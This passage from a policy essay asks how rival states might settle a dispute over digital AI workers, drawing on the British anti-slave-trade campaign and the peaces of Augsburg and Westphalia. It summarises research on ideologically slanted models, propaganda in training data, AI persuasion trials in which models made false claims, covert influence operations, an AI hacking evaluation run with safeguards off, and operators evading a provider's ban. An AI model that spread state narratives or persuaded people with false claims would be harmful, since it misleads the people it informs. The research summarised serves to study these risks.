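Kaufmann and Pape explain Britain's willingness to bear these burdens mainly by its domestic politics. The core of the movement was Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church, and feared that God would punish England for it. Their three largest denominations made up only about 6 per cent of adults in the mid-1830s, but the main parties were so evenly matched that neither could ignore them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by Gwee and Tan of the votes on ending the naval patrols,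 which found that principled opposition to the trade was the main reason for supporting the patrols. The two accounts seem compatible, since the close balance between the parties explains how politicians who opposed the trade on principle got their way. If P is similar, it is most likely to make sacrifices over Q's workers when those workers become part of an argument about what kind of country P should be. This is only a hypothesis, because Kaufmann and Pape have just one clear case of a moral campaign that required such sacrifices.

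Historians also disagree about what ended the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape credit British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of it. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012) argues that force was ineffective for long periods. In 1817 a British judge ruled that the navy had no right to free Africans by "trampling on the independence of other states in Europe", so Britain needed a treaty with each country before it could search that country's ships. Slavers changed flags or forged papers, and by one estimate the patrols stopped only about a tenth of the traffic. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831 but did little to enforce the law. It passed another law in 1850, after British warships had moved against its slavers. This time enforcement worked, partly because the Brazilian state had grown stronger and its leaders had changed their calculations. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on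 Trial*, gives more weight to the treaties and the courts that enforced them. Because pressure, law and Brazilian politics coincided around 1850, it is hard to say how much each would have achieved alone.

Intervention could also grow into conquest. In 1851 Britain installed a more cooperative ruler in Lagos, in what is now Nigeria, partly to stop the enslavement of African Christians. It intervened again in 1853 and annexed Lagos in 1861.

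Britain was much bolder with weak countries than with strong ones. It searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without permission, but suspended its search agreement with France when the French objected. The United States did little to stop slavers using its flag until 1862. If Q is as powerful as P, the French and American cases are the better guide.

The campaign also mainly targeted the trade, which crossed the sea, and much less slavery inside other countries. Slavery remained legal in Cuba and Brazil until the 1880s. P might similarly try to stop Q from exporting workers and leave those inside Q alone. Cutting off the trade hurt Cuban and Brazilian planters because so many of their slaves died that they needed a steady supply of new captives. Q, however, can copy its workers at home, so a blockade would do little to reduce their number unless Q depended on foreign chips to run them.

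## How far can AI carry one state's values into another?

If P had something like Walzer's imaginary chemical, it could end the quarrel by changing what Q's citizens think about digital workers, and Q could do the same to P. No AI system that researchers have tested can do anything close to this. But states can exert weaker influence by exporting AI models that reflect their outlook, publishing text for foreign developers to train on, using chatbots to argue with foreigners, running covert propaganda campaigns, and breaking into foreign computer networks.

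### Exported models

A chatbot's description of a politician usually implies some judgement of them, even if its makers never chose one. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used such descriptions to compare 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. They then pasted each description into a new conversation with the same model and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. This method has an advantage over asking a model directly for its political opinions, because the answers to direct questions change a lot with the wording.

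More than half of the variation they found lay along a single line from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The contrast was especially clear between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders higher, with a few exceptions.

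The same model also judged people differently depending on the language of the question, and the gaps between languages resembled the gaps between regions of origin. Models from the same country differed too, the American ones mainly over progressive values. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview. Their method can't show whether the creators intended this, and the models they tested date from 2024.

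The US government has studied the narrower question of whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's official positions. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's answers matched about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This looks more like censorship for a domestic audience than an attempt to convert foreigners, although a government that wanted to convert them could presumably have an export version trained to do so.

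CAISI also tested models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that they echoed inaccurate party narratives four times as often as American models did, though the ratio alone doesn't show how often that was. CAISI is also hardly neutral. It is part of the US standards agency, NIST, whose announcement of the results quoted the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

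A slanted model matters only if foreigners use it. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A June 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argues that open weights and aggressive pricing are spreading Chinese systems around the world and making other countries dependent on them. Digital Watch reports that downloads of DeepSeek models rose by nearly 1,000 per cent after January 2025. However, downloads are a poor guide to use, because a company can download a model once and offer it to a million customers, and some downloaded copies may never be run.

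Those customers may not know they are using a Chinese model. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, in *Guided Intelligence*, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's "information guidance", a policy of steering public opinion by selecting content as well as censoring it. Europeans could therefore pick up Chinese government narratives from a chatbot with a local brand name.

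There is also evidence that the slant can disappear. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes researchers who asked a DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and were told there was no evidence that the camps existed. A second model, which a developer had distilled from the first (roughly, trained on its outputs), said evidence shows that the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The two findings may differ because the developers retrained their models to different degrees. If so, Q couldn't count on its views surviving once P's companies had adapted Q's models, but it could expect some of them to survive in products whose developers did little retraining.

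### Text for foreign models to learn from

A state can also try to influence models that other countries build. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so a government that publishes enough of it will shape some of what the models learn. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues found large quantities of material from China's Publicity Department in open Chinese-language training datasets. Commercial models had memorised distinctive propaganda phrases at much higher rates than phrases from other documents. The models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English.

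That difference might come from Chinese culture rather than propaganda. To separate the two, Waight and colleagues further trained an open-weight model on Chinese state propaganda. Its answers about Chinese institutions and leaders became more positive. This is good evidence that propaganda can have this effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from propaganda.

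Chatbots that search the web can also pick up propaganda without being trained on it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites 33 per cent of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025) and got a much lower figure, about 5 per cent. They think chatbots mostly rely on such sites when few trustworthy sources have covered a question. If they are right, flooding the web works best on neglected subjects. Q might succeed with a false story about an accident in one of P's smaller towns, but would struggle to control chatbots' answers about whether digital workers suffer, because philosophers, scientists and P's own government would have written about that.

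### Persuasive conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *Science*, reports the largest trial of AI persuasion so far. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive version moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

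In the study, training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person and making the model bigger both helped less. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate, and about 30 per cent of the claims from the most persuasive version were wrong.

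In a second study, *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters during real elections to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This effect is small but several times larger than researchers usually find for political advertisements. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, supporters of the opposing candidate moved about 10 points. Here too the models relied on factual claims, some of them false, and they made more false claims when arguing for candidates on the right.

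These results are more impressive than anything in the deliberation experiments, where the AI wasn't trying to persuade anyone. But volunteers in a study have agreed to talk with a chatbot, and a foreign government can't make anyone do that. Suppose P's chatbot moves each person it talks to by 10 points, 40 per cent of the effect lasts a month, and one in twenty of Q's citizens has a conversation. A month later, average opinion in Q will have moved by 0.2 points. P would do far better if Q's citizens already used its exported model every day to write their emails and help their children with homework, since the model could then bring up the workers whenever the subject arose.

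As in the deliberation experiments, nobody in these trials stood to lose a livelihood by changing their mind, as many people in Q would.

### Covert campaigns

Most of the covert campaigns that OpenAI has caught using its models have failed. The company rates them from 1 to 6 by how far they spread beyond the accounts that started them, and few score above 2. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posed as participants in an American argument over data centres. In another Chinese campaign, about technology and tariffs, OpenAI found that most posts got little or no response. Russian operators built a fake think tank with misattributed academic papers and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI judged that the think tank had reached relatively small audiences.

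Two campaigns that the company exposed in October 2026 had more impact. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4, and that these were the first campaigns it had reported that it considers high-impact. The Russians ran a Latin American research centre under the name of an invented director, Mia Clark. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They spread a fake recording in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, they released another fake recording, in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to issue a denial.

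The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But the articles often attracted few comments, and the operators' AI-written social media posts got few likes, views or replies.

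AI mattered less to these campaigns than one might expect. Local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, produced most of the research centre's material. The operators used ChatGPT for forged documents, scripts and office work. OpenAI said that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". *Cheap Tricks* (2025), by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy of the research company Graphika, finds that AI has helped propagandists work faster and on a larger scale, although many researchers had expected it to make propaganda more sophisticated.

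A high rating also doesn't mean that a campaign changed anyone's mind. A government denies a rumour because it has spread, and people can hear a rumour about Ukraine's consul without changing their view of the war. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but says it is still unclear whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

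However, OpenAI can only report on operators who use its models and get caught, so its reports may leave out the most skilful. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes leaked documents suggesting that a Chinese company, GoLaxy, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. AI agents that remember past conversations could also run thousands of fake personas for months, each slowly befriending real people. That would make covert campaigns more like the long conversations that worked in the persuasion trials.

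### Breaking into networks

A state that can't persuade a foreign institution might still be able to break into its computers. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its hardest test yet of whether AI can do this, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate weak point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

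Hacking can stop an institution from working much more easily than it can change its views. An intruder with this ability could steal P's secrets, publish its ministers' private messages or shut down its welfare offices. It could even tamper with an AI system that P's officials rely on, so that the system understated evidence of suffering, but P would probably reverse the change as soon as it discovered it.

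### Why division may be easier than conversion

The political scientist James Fearon expects AI to be better at dividing foreign societies than at converting them. He makes the case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI would let one state conquer another that has nuclear weapons. He considers terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction and "mass subversion" more likely dangers. Mass subversion refers to influence campaigns that spread so much distrust that a society can no longer act together, even to deal with AI.

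Karl Mueller notes in the same collection that some enthusiasts for advanced AI have suggested it could "reprogram" a rival's political system. Fearon agrees that an AI able to persuade huge majorities of whatever its owner wanted would have a godlike power that nobody could do much about, but he finds the idea fanciful. He thinks social media have already split democratic publics into dozens of groups with separate accounts of reality and made people less willing to trust anyone, and that AI will probably produce more of the same.

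This is a guess, as Fearon says, but it fits the campaigns in Latin America. A frightening rumour about the water supply only has to be believable for a day, and the people who spread it don't need anyone to adopt Russian values. The persuasion trials are the best evidence against the guess, since participants did move in the direction the researchers chose. But they moved only a few points, and the effect mostly faded within a month, which falls far short of Fearon's huge majorities.

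If he is right, subversion would help Q more than P. P wants Q to give up an industry, which is difficult and would take a government that can pass laws and a public that trusts it. A divided Q would probably leave the licences as they are. Q only wants P to leave it alone, and a P whose citizens can't agree on what is true would struggle to keep up a costly foreign campaign for sixty years, as Britain did. So AI propaganda may be more useful to a state that wants nothing to change than to one with a moral cause.

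Fearon also doubts that governments could agree to limit such campaigns. Individuals, small groups and states are all tempted to spread propaganda, whereas rival powers share an interest in keeping biological weapons away from terrorists. And P would have trouble telling whether Q had broken an agreement or some of Q's citizens had acted on their own.

### What the defences cost

The companies that run AI models can refuse to help propagandists. In February 2026 OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations*, 2026). But the Russian operators in Latin America got around OpenAI's ban on users in Russia by disguising their location, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a company monitoring them.

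Developers can also filter propaganda out of their training data. This is fairly easy when the propaganda is only on a newspaper's own website, but much harder once thousands of other sites have copied the articles. Someone also has to decide what counts as propaganda. P's government would be tempted to apply the label to any foreign text claiming that digital workers feel nothing, even though some of it would be honest science.

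A country can build its own models instead. German developers designed Teuken to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. In the test by Buyl and colleagues, its answers in French and Spanish differed considerably from those of other models, so a developer can evidently give a model a distinctive outlook. But Teuken has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 405 billion for the largest American model in the study with a published size. Most citizens would choose a capable foreign model over a mediocre domestic one unless their government forbade it.

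Provenance checks are less drastic. A government could require companies to tell customers which model a chatbot is built on, which would close the gap that worries the Swedish agency. It could also test foreign models as they appear. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. CAISI and its British counterpart have since published a joint assessment within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dealt with hacking, though, and a test for moral slant would be harder to design because the testers would first have to agree on what an unslanted answer looks like.

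Citizens could also have AI advisers to check what other people's chatbots tell them. This is promising because persuasive models make many factual claims that an adviser could check, and many of those claims are wrong. A simpler measure is to remind people to think about accuracy before they share something. Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand (2026) discuss such reminders in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, along with research on chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories. But an adviser that can talk people out of false beliefs can also talk them out of true ones, so citizens would need a reason to trust whoever built it. If P's government supplies the adviser, a ministry would again be deciding which beliefs need correcting.

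All these defences work better the less open a country is. A state that already controls what its citizens read can easily block foreign models, but P, if it is a democracy, would have to give up some of the freedom it is trying to protect. Blocking foreign models might also shut out good arguments. A slave-owning country with perfect filters would never have heard Britain's case against the slave trade. If Q's citizens are wrong about their workers, they might first hear it from a foreign chatbot.

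### From opinions to institutions

Conversation is the method best shown to change opinions, but changing opinions may not change the law. Q's government could keep licensing the workers even after most citizens turned against them, if the companies that own them had more influence than voters. In Britain, by contrast, a small minority campaigning against the slave trade changed national policy. P might therefore achieve more by persuading a few thousand well-placed people in Q than by shifting the whole population's opinion by a fraction of a point.

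If P's civil servants used a model from Q to summarise evidence and draft rules, Q's assumptions could also enter P's administration without anyone being persuaded of them. CNAS is right to worry about dependence for this reason, but the studies of model ideology only looked at how models describe people and answer questions. They didn't examine whether officials who use a model make different decisions.

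The persuasion trials have a similar limit. Each participant heard from one chatbot, usually in a single conversation of a few minutes. The citizens of P and Q would hear from both sides for years, with each side's AI answering the other's arguments. Their effects might largely cancel out, the side with the better facts might slowly win, or people might stop listening to either.

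## Could rival states simply leave each other alone?

P and Q could give up both persuasion and force. P would keep its ban, and Q would keep its workers. Political philosophers call this a modus vivendi, an arrangement in which parties who disagree live in peace because it suits each of them, not because they share principles.

### The case for a modus vivendi

The best-known modern defence of the idea is John Gray's *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). Gray, a British political philosopher, argues that liberals have meant two things by toleration. Some, such as John Locke and Immanuel Kant, saw liberal institutions as right for everyone and expected free argument to lead people towards the best way of life. Others, such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume, wanted only terms of peace among people who would go on living differently. Gray prefers the second view because he thinks many good ways of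 life are incompatible and no common scale ranks them, so a lasting disagreement doesn't show that anyone has made a mistake. If he is right, P and Q could both reason well for centuries and still disagree.

The New York Review of Books quotes Gray praising Singapore, where he says people may believe and worship as they like but may not try to convert others. He suggests this may be partly why Singapore has had less religious strife than some liberal countries. P and Q could similarly forbid their companies and AI systems to campaign in each other's territory, but this would keep out good arguments as well as propaganda.

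Gray's tolerance has limits, since he counts torture and genocide as evils in any way of life. P complains that Q may be torturing its workers, and Q would reply that there is nobody to torture. So both governments could accept Gray's theory and still disagree about whether it requires P to leave Q alone.

They might also disagree about what leaving each other alone means. In *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, a review of Gray's book, Hausheer points out that one group may see intrusion in what another considers peaceful coexistence. Q might think P is interfering by refusing to buy goods that digital workers made, while P might think Q is interfering by selling them. Hausheer adds that a warrior nation may prefer dominating others, or going down fighting, to living in peace with them.

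### Would the peace outlast the balance of power?

The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *On the Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, argued that an arrangement resting only on self-interest or group interest cannot be stable, because it depends on "a fortuitous conjunction of contingencies". Two rival states may keep a treaty as long as each would lose more than it gained by breaking it. But each would still like to get its way over the other, and will do so if it grows strong enough. Rawls's example is the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it could.

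France is a good example of what he feared. In 1598 King Henri IV issued the Edict of Nantes, which gave French Protestants limited rights to worship and let them keep fortified towns. Dees argues in *Establishing Toleration* that the edict never really worked, because Catholics and Protestants did not learn to trust each other. Both sides more or less trusted Henri, but he died in 1610. The crown took away the Protestants' military strongholds in 1629, and Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685.

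Rawls's alternative is an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral or religious views each find reasons within their own view to support the same political principles, and so would keep to them even after becoming stronger. This is much less demanding than the convergence that Moorhouse and MacAskill doubted, since people need to agree only about how to share a political system. Rawls also thought that a modus vivendi could turn into such a consensus, as people who first accepted toleration out of weakness came to value it. Ferrara, in *How to accommodate modus vivendi within normative political theory*, argues that Gray misread Rawls, who meant the consensus as a goal or a yardstick. Rawls and Gray therefore need not disagree about where divided societies start.

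In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls applied similar ideas to relations between countries. He thought liberal states should tolerate "decent" non-liberal ones, which consult their own people in some way, respect basic human rights and do not attack others. His example is an invented country, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office. He thought liberal states should treat Kazanistan as an equal and not pressure it to become liberal. Peace between such countries could last, in his view, because it rests on mutual respect as well as a balance of forces.

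Rawls did not extend this tolerance to "outlaw states", which are aggressive or violate basic human rights, including freedom from slavery. In a footnote he imagined a society like that of the Aztecs, which threatens no other country but enslaves its lower class and uses some of them for human sacrifice. He thought outsiders had at least some case for intervening. So P would first have to decide whether Q is more like Kazanistan or the Aztecs, which depends on whether digital workers can be enslaved at all. Because that question is a large part of their dispute, Rawls's approach offers P and Q a stable peace only if they have already settled much of what divides them.

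Later defenders of modus vivendi reply that people usually have more than one reason for keeping the peace. The political theorist John Horton argues that these reasons can include prudence, habit and moral conviction, and that an arrangement can be legitimate without everyone accepting it for the same ones. The philosopher Fabian Wendt, in *Compromise, Peace and Public Justification* (2016), argues that peace has moral value of its own, so people can have moral reasons to accept terms they think unjust. P's ministers might believe that Q is doing something terrible but that a war would be worse. That reason for peace would remain when P became stronger, because a war would still kill people, but it would weaken if AI gave P a way to stop Q quickly and without bloodshed.

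### What happened after the Peace of Augsburg

The longest test of the idea took place in the Holy Roman Empire, which consisted of hundreds of mostly German territories under an emperor with limited power. After years of conflict, including open war, its Catholic and Lutheran princes made peace at Augsburg in 1555. Each secular prince could choose either faith for his territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave, although lords kept their rights over serfs, so a serf might have to stay. The treaty did not protect Calvinists or smaller groups such as the Anabaptists.

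The Empire then went 63 years without a general religious war, longer than the Cold War lasted, even though many on each side believed the other was leading souls to hell.

Trouble came where the treaty was vague or one side had never accepted its terms. The treaty made no provision for princes who became Calvinists. The Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor, converted anyway in the 1560s, while insisting that he still counted legally as a Lutheran.

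Church territories caused a more dangerous dispute. Catholics had insisted that a prince-bishop who left the Church must give up his lands, but the Lutherans had never agreed to this. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne announced his conversion to Protestantism, and he soon married and tried to keep his territory. Cologne also had one of the seven votes in choosing the emperor. Protestants already held three, so they would have had a majority if he had succeeded. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out.

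The institutions that might have settled such disputes gradually stopped working. After Protestants attacked a Catholic procession in the city of Donauwörth in 1606, the emperor punished the city and let the Duke of Bavaria occupy it. In 1608, Protestant princes walked out of the imperial diet, the Empire's assembly, and formed a military alliance. Catholic princes formed their own the next year. When Protestant nobles in Bohemia revolted against their Catholic king in 1618, outsiders on both sides joined in. The war lasted thirty years and, by a common estimate, killed about a fifth of the Empire's people.

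The historian Peter H. Wilson argues in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009) that the Thirty Years' War was not inevitable, so its outbreak doesn't show that the Peace of Augsburg was bound to fail. Bohemia, where the war began, also had its own religious guarantees, separate from those of 1555. The course of the war supports Rawls more clearly than its origins do. By 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II was winning, and he ordered Protestants to return the church lands they had taken since 1552 and confirmed that Calvinists had no legal protection. He presented this as the correct reading of the Peace of Augsburg. The stronger side could therefore impose its own interpretation of the treaty without renouncing it.

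### How the Peace of Westphalia limited rulers

The Peace of Westphalia corrected several of these faults in 1648. Its two treaties gave Calvinists the same legal protection as Catholics and Lutherans. In most of the Empire, they also restored church property and public worship to what they had been on 1 January 1624. Protestants had wanted a date in 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics had wanted a later one.

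The reference date took away much of the power Augsburg had given princes. A ruler who changed religion could no longer make the whole territory change too. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Subjects who belonged to one of the three recognised faiths but had no right to public worship could generally pray at home. Rulers who wanted them to leave had to give several years' notice under the treaty. In the imperial diet, Catholics and Protestants now discussed religious questions separately and had to reach agreement, so neither side could outvote the other. The emperor, however, exempted most of his own family's lands from the religious terms.

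Breaches continued. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered the expulsion of about 20,000 Protestants and gave some of them only days to leave. But the Empire never had another religious war like the Thirty Years' War before it dissolved in 1806. Exhaustion must have helped, and so did a legal system that let people complain about a violation without starting a war.

Writers on international relations often use "Westphalian sovereignty" to mean that each state rules at home and outsiders stay out. Many historians regard this as a myth. Andreas Osiander argued in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001) that the 1648 treaties of Westphalia established neither sovereignty in this sense nor a rule against intervention. The German princes remained under imperial law, and France and Sweden became guarantors of the settlement, which gave them legal grounds to interfere.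 If anything, the principle that rulers could choose their subjects' religion belongs more to the Peace of Augsburg (1555). The Westphalian settlement lasted longer than Augsburg, and it protected some subjects from their rulers and gave outsiders a part in enforcing it.

### Would similar conditions hold for P and Q?

This history suggests that coexistence is easier when borders are clear, dissenters can leave, no side is strong enough to overrule the others, and outsiders can tolerate what happens across the border.

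Digital work makes borders unclear. Suppose a company from Q rents a data centre in a third country, runs its workers there and sells the results to customers in P. All three governments could claim that the matter was at least partly domestic. The United States already has this problem with computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Space would cause the same trouble as Cologne, because its future is open and whichever side gains it could outweigh the other. P and Q would need to agree on a rule for new territory before either had much to lose from it.

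The right to leave helped keep the peace in Germany because it gave people an alternative to rebelling or asking a foreign prince for help. In Q, though, the humans who object can leave while the workers stay. If the most committed protesters emigrate, Q's government becomes more secure and the workers lose their defenders. The workers resemble the serfs of 1555, whose masters could refuse to release them. Even if Q granted them a right to leave, workers designed to enjoy their jobs would never ask to go, and a worker who sent a copy to P would still be in Q unless Q deleted the original.

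AI could also upset the balance of power much faster than Europe's princes could. If Q's economy doubled every two years and P's every four, as in the earlier example, states that signed a treaty as equals would be very unequal within a decade. (Whether either could gain a lead large enough to impose its answer is a separate question.) P would know when signing that a promise it trusted in the first year might be unreliable by the eighth.

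A treaty could freeze each side's position at a reference date, as Westphalia did with church property. P and Q might record how many workers Q ran on a certain day, or which orbits each side held, and promise to keep to those limits. A freeze suited church property because nobody expected the number of monasteries to grow quickly. For Q, a cap on workers would mean giving up most of its future growth. Q would give up less if the treaty froze each side's share of some resource instead, but the number of workers could still rise without limit. P and Q would also have to check each other's numbers, which is harder with software than with churches.

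The most important condition may be how much each side minds what the other does. P's wish to end Q's practice is a meddlesome preference, and a strong one if P is confident that the workers suffer. The German example gives some hope, because Catholics and Protestants cared at least as much about souls as P cares about digital workers, and they made peace while they still cared. They accepted limits on what their concern entitled them to do, and in 1648 they also gained some protection for fellow believers abroad. P might find it easier to leave Q alone if Q guaranteed its workers some minimum treatment, but the two states would then be bargaining over Q's practice.

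There are two reasons to be less hopeful. A prince's subjects could petition, take legal action or appeal to friends abroad, while Q's workers might have no legal standing at all. And if Q copied more workers every year, what P considered a wrong would grow while P waited. Even if P tolerated a million workers it suspected were suffering, it might not tolerate a billion.

A treaty should also leave room for answers nobody has thought of yet. If P and Q recognised only banning and licensing, their treaty would not protect a third state that gave its digital workers citizenship and the vote, just as the Peace of Augsburg did not protect Calvinists. AI may produce new moral positions much faster than the Reformation did.

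### What the United States and China have agreed

China has made non-interference an official principle of AI governance. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty and follow each other's laws when supplying AI products. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". It also says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system. ChinaTalk's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance* expected the principle to become central to China's AI diplomacy.

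If both P and Q followed this principle, Q could keep its workers, and neither could use AI to change the other's politics. China does not appear to have enforced it on everyone within its borders, since OpenAI has reported several covert campaigns that probably came from China. The same document also commits AI developers to "humanity's common values", which it lists as peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. President Xi Jinping repeated the phrase in a July 2026 speech that also called for respecting the beauty of each civilisation, according to the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Almost any government could sign such a list, because each can decide for itself what justice and freedom require.

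The US government also dislikes outside control of AI, though for different reasons. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who welcomed talks with China but said they must not "drift toward global governance". So each government has reasons to keep others out of its AI policy, which is a reasonable starting point for a modus vivendi.

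After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. By mid-November the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

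Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. Trump warned at the same talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

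The most specific commitment came from Bessent, who said, according to AsiaOne, that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

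All these talks concern accidents, attacks and loss of control, which both governments want to avoid whatever else they believe. None of the published terms covers digital minds, the redesign of human beings, claims in space or how far a government may shape its citizens' beliefs. That is a sensible way to begin, since two states can warn each other about a dangerous model without agreeing on moral questions. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The article suggests that modest steps could still follow.

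One phrase the two governments share, "human control", does touch on a value question. For now, human control is mostly a safety measure. But if some AI systems turn out to matter morally, a promise to keep all of them under human control permanently would also settle how far they may govern themselves, and both governments could make that decision without ever discussing it.

A few experts would like rival states to discuss value questions openly. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries also talk about ethical questions such as how to define human identity. Sun hopes this would build trust. The talks could instead reveal disagreements that both governments have managed to ignore, but those disagreements would be easier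 to deal with now than after one country had built its economy on its answer.

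## Would the rivalry follow the pattern of the Cold War?

If P and Q could neither agree nor leave each other alone, they might still stop short of war. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals for more than forty years and never openly fought each other, largely because both had nuclear weapons. Instead they built rival alliances, armed and paid friendly governments, and tried to weaken the other side from within through radio broadcasts, secret funding and coups. But wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, in which one or both powers took part, killed millions of people.

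P and Q could compete in much the same way. P might offer cheap AI and access to its markets to any country that banned digital workers suspected of suffering, while Q offered the workers themselves. Governments that had never thought about machine suffering would then have to take a position on it, and they would probably choose one for reasons unrelated to whether machines suffer.

### Why a difference in values might become a contest

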